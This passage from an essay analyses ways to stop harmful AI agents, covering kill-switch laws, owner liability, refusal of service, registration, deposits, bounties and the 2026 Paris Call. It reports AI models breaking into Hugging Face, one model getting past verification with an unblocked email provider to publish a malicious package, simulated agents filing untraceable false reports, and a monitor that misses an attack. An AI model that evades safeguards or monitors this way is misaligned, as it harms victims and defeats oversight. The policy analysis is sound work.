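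Disabling an agent works whether or not it cares about penalties, but somebody has to control the computers it runs on. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. One official would decide and one company would carry out the order, so neither would have to wait for other enforcers to act. Developers would also have to report certain serious incidents, but only those outside structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so the reporting rule would probably not have covered it.

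A developer's off switch doesn't reach copies that run elsewhere. The OpenAI models worked through many short-lived computing environments, which they directed from public services that kept changing. Hugging Face could remove the models from its own machines but could not have shut down the whole operation.

Holding an agent's owner liable avoids both difficulties, if the agent has an owner. A California law passed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A company that expects to pay for damage its agents cause has good reason to monitor them, and it has the records to do so. But someone still has to bring the case, and Hugging Face preferred not to. Liability also fails for the untethered agents Cowen and Pearson discuss, because those agents have no owner within reach.

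### Refusing to do business with an agent

Even an agent without an owner has to get computing power from somebody. Cowen and Pearson suggest requiring agents to register and to show a digital credential whenever they buy something or open an account. Banks, cloud providers and other businesses would turn away any agent without one. They cite the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag. Ports can refuse to let such a ship dock even though nobody can force it to register.

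A cloud provider that refuses to serve an AI agent loses a sale, whereas a person who refuses a favour in the model of shunning saves a token. As more providers refuse, the agent becomes willing to pay more, so the last one still serving it earns the most.

Nearly every provider has to refuse the agent, because it needs only one. If each provider refuses 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three providers will all refuse in 86 per cent of cases, but twenty will all refuse in only 36 per cent. Refusal is therefore much more promising for something that a few companies sell, such as large amounts of computing power, than for something anyone can supply.

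Claude Mythos 5 ran into this kind of obstacle when it tried to publish its malicious package. The registry required an email address, and the email service the model tried required a phone number. The model could neither find a free number nor pay for one. These businesses' ordinary rules against abuse turned it away automatically, so none of them had to notice that they were dealing with a dangerous AI. But the model then found a free email provider that the registry hadn't blocked, and that one gap was enough to get around the earlier refusals.

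Cowen and Pearson propose making anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for what it does. This is second-order punishment imposed by a court. If a provider earns 5 from serving an agent but has a one in ten chance of paying 100 in damages, it does better to refuse. The court loses no sale by enforcing the rule, and the provider can't leave it to competitors to refuse the agent. However, this brings back a central authority, at least within one country, and a provider beyond the court's reach can keep serving the agent.

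In a response to their essay, Broughel points to spam as a case where private refusal worked without such a rule. Sending an email is almost free, so spammers send millions. No government stopped them, but a handful of companies came to run most inboxes and learned to filter out spam. Each company benefits from filtering because its own customers hate spam, and once the filter exists, blocking another message takes almost no effort.

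He also suggests charging a small fee for every transaction an agent makes, which cloud and payment companies could collect. At one cent per transaction, an agent making a hundred transactions a day would pay a dollar a day, and one making ten million would pay 100,000 dollars. Nobody would have to judge which agents are dangerous. The fee discourages abuse that depends on huge numbers of transactions, but an agent could do serious damage with only a few.

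Refusing service can also harm the innocent. From 2013 to 2017, a US Justice Department programme called Operation Choke Point pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel blames the choice of targets, not the method, and thinks a law that openly names the prohibited conduct would avoid a repeat. Still, a bank that is liable for serving the wrong agent but faces no penalty for turning away a harmless one will tend to refuse too often.

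Cowen and Pearson concede that agents determined to evade the rules could use private hardware, stolen credentials or providers that don't comply. They expect registration to catch mainly agents that were already mostly law-abiding. Broughel replies that criminals also evade the rules requiring banks to identify their customers, and nobody abandons those rules for that reason. He is right that a partial barrier can be worth having, but it is less reassuring if the few agents that get past it are also the most dangerous.

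### Deposits and bounties

A registered agent could also have to put up a deposit, which it would lose if it broke the rules. Cowen and Pearson compare this to the capital that banks must hold, which makes their shareholders bear more of the losses on a bad bet. The agent or its backer provides the money in advance, so an enforcer doesn't have to track down the agent's assets afterwards. Victims can receive compensation from the deposit even if the threat of losing it didn't deter the agent.

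To deter a selfish agent, the deposit has to exceed the gain from a violation divided by the chance of getting caught. If a violation brings the agent 20 and an enforcer catches one in ten, the deposit must be above 200. An agent with only 100 to lose faces an expected loss of 10, which is less than the 20 it gains. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Liability adds no deterrence beyond the value of what a court can seize, and a capable agent may be able to cause far more damage than it could pay for.

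Insurance could fill part of the gap, as it does for drivers who could never pay for a serious accident. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would gain by checking an agent before covering it. But insurers price policies on past behaviour, and an agent that can return under a new identity can leave its record behind. An agent may also take less care once insured.

One institution could hold all the deposits, but agents would have no reason to pay a deposit unless enough businesses refused to deal with agents that hadn't paid. Deposits therefore depend on the same wide participation as refusal of service. A country could attract business by requiring smaller deposits than its neighbours. Cowen and Pearson also warn that very high requirements would push agents towards places without them.

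Part of a forfeited deposit could pay a bounty to whoever proved the violation. In the first example, an enforcer facing the stronger agent was 3.5 short of breaking even. Enforcement succeeds a quarter of the time, so a bounty paid only for success would have to exceed 14 for the enforcer to come out ahead, which is more than the 10 the enforcer gains by stopping the agent.

Anonymity could achieve the same thing for less. If the agent can't find out who acted against it, the enforcer no longer expects a loss from retaliation. The enforcer's benefit of 2.5 then exceeds the direct cost of 2, so acting is worthwhile without a bounty. But anonymous accusers can lie more safely, and in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents got rid of competitors by filing reports that the targets couldn't trace. Any such system would need a reliable way to check accusations, and that would also need funding.

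Bounties also suit common violations better than rare ones. Few people would spend years watching for one disastrous act that may never happen.

### What the Paris Call asks of its signatories

Governments and companies can also promise to act together, as some did on 9 November 2026 by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

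In the text, developers promise to be able to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Each developer can keep this promise alone, so it is useful even if few others sign. The developer bears the expense and may fall behind a rival that keeps its models running. The promise doesn't cover copies outside the developer's control.

The signatories also commit to sharing information about serious incidents. A company that reports one risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while everyone else learns what to look for. It could avoid those risks by reading other companies' reports and publishing none, just as Vaid's agents could read a warning without posting one. Sharing can begin with two companies, and each new participant makes it more valuable. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that one honest report can prompt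 another.

Joint limits on dangerous models would be the hardest to agree on, and the Call contains none. Nearly every leading developer would have to take part, because a single outsider could build what the others had given up. Outsiders would also gain customers from developers that complied. The Call sets no penalty for signatories that break their promises, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks means of enforcement. It also puts no pressure on outsiders, whereas members of a climate club would charge nonmembers a tariff and might profit from doing so.

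A stronger pledge could commit its members to act together against an agent once one of them had identified it. If ten enforcers face the stronger agent and it can retaliate against only one of them, each runs a 2 per cent risk of retaliation instead of 20 per cent, and the expected loss falls from 4 to 0.4. Adding the direct cost of 2 gives 2.4, just below the expected benefit of 2.5. Acting together would therefore be worthwhile even if ten enforcers were no more likely to succeed than one.

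But each enforcer would still do better by leaving the work to the other nine. A quorum helps if the group needs every member, for example because each controls part of the infrastructure the agent uses. Otherwise, the pledge has to include punishment for those who stay out. Numbers may also protect enforcers less well from software than from a human offender. A deserter can fight back against only a few Turkana warriors at a time, but an agent that can run many copies of itself might retaliate against all ten enforcers at once.

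### Large victims and thinly spread losses

No pledge is necessary when one victim has enough at stake. With a 25 per cent chance of success and a total cost of 6, an enforcer acts alone if stopping the agent is worth more than 24. A company that stands to lose 1,000 has an expected benefit of 250 and won't wait for others. The students who could recover stolen money most cheaply behaved similarly, and the rest left the job to them. A large cloud provider or a government whose own systems are under attack might be this kind of enforcer.

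An agent could avoid provoking anyone by spreading the damage. If it takes 20 from each of fifty victims, it does 1,000 in damage, but no victim finds it worthwhile to respond. An insurer that covered all fifty would have the full 1,000 at stake, and a regulator or non-profit could act on the victims' behalf. These organisations don't need every victim's help, but someone has to fund them before the damage occurs.

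An agent can also wear enforcers down by returning under a new identity. The benefit of 10 in the first example assumes that the agent stays stopped. If it can return after a tenth of the expected time, stopping it is worth only 1. Even against the weaker agent, the enforcer would then expect a benefit of 0.5 at a cost of 4. Disguise also lowers the chance of success and could lead an enforcer to attack someone who had done nothing.

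Business ties can also weaken enforcement, because those best placed to act may have the most to lose by doing so. A cloud provider knows a good deal about its largest customers, who also bring it substantial revenue. A company that depends on a developer's models may also hesitate to sue that developer.

The break-ins of 2026 tested only some of these difficulties. Hugging Face had trouble attributing the attack, but only for days, because the agent's owner came forward. In the four Claude cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise, and the research model stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one with nothing real at stake.
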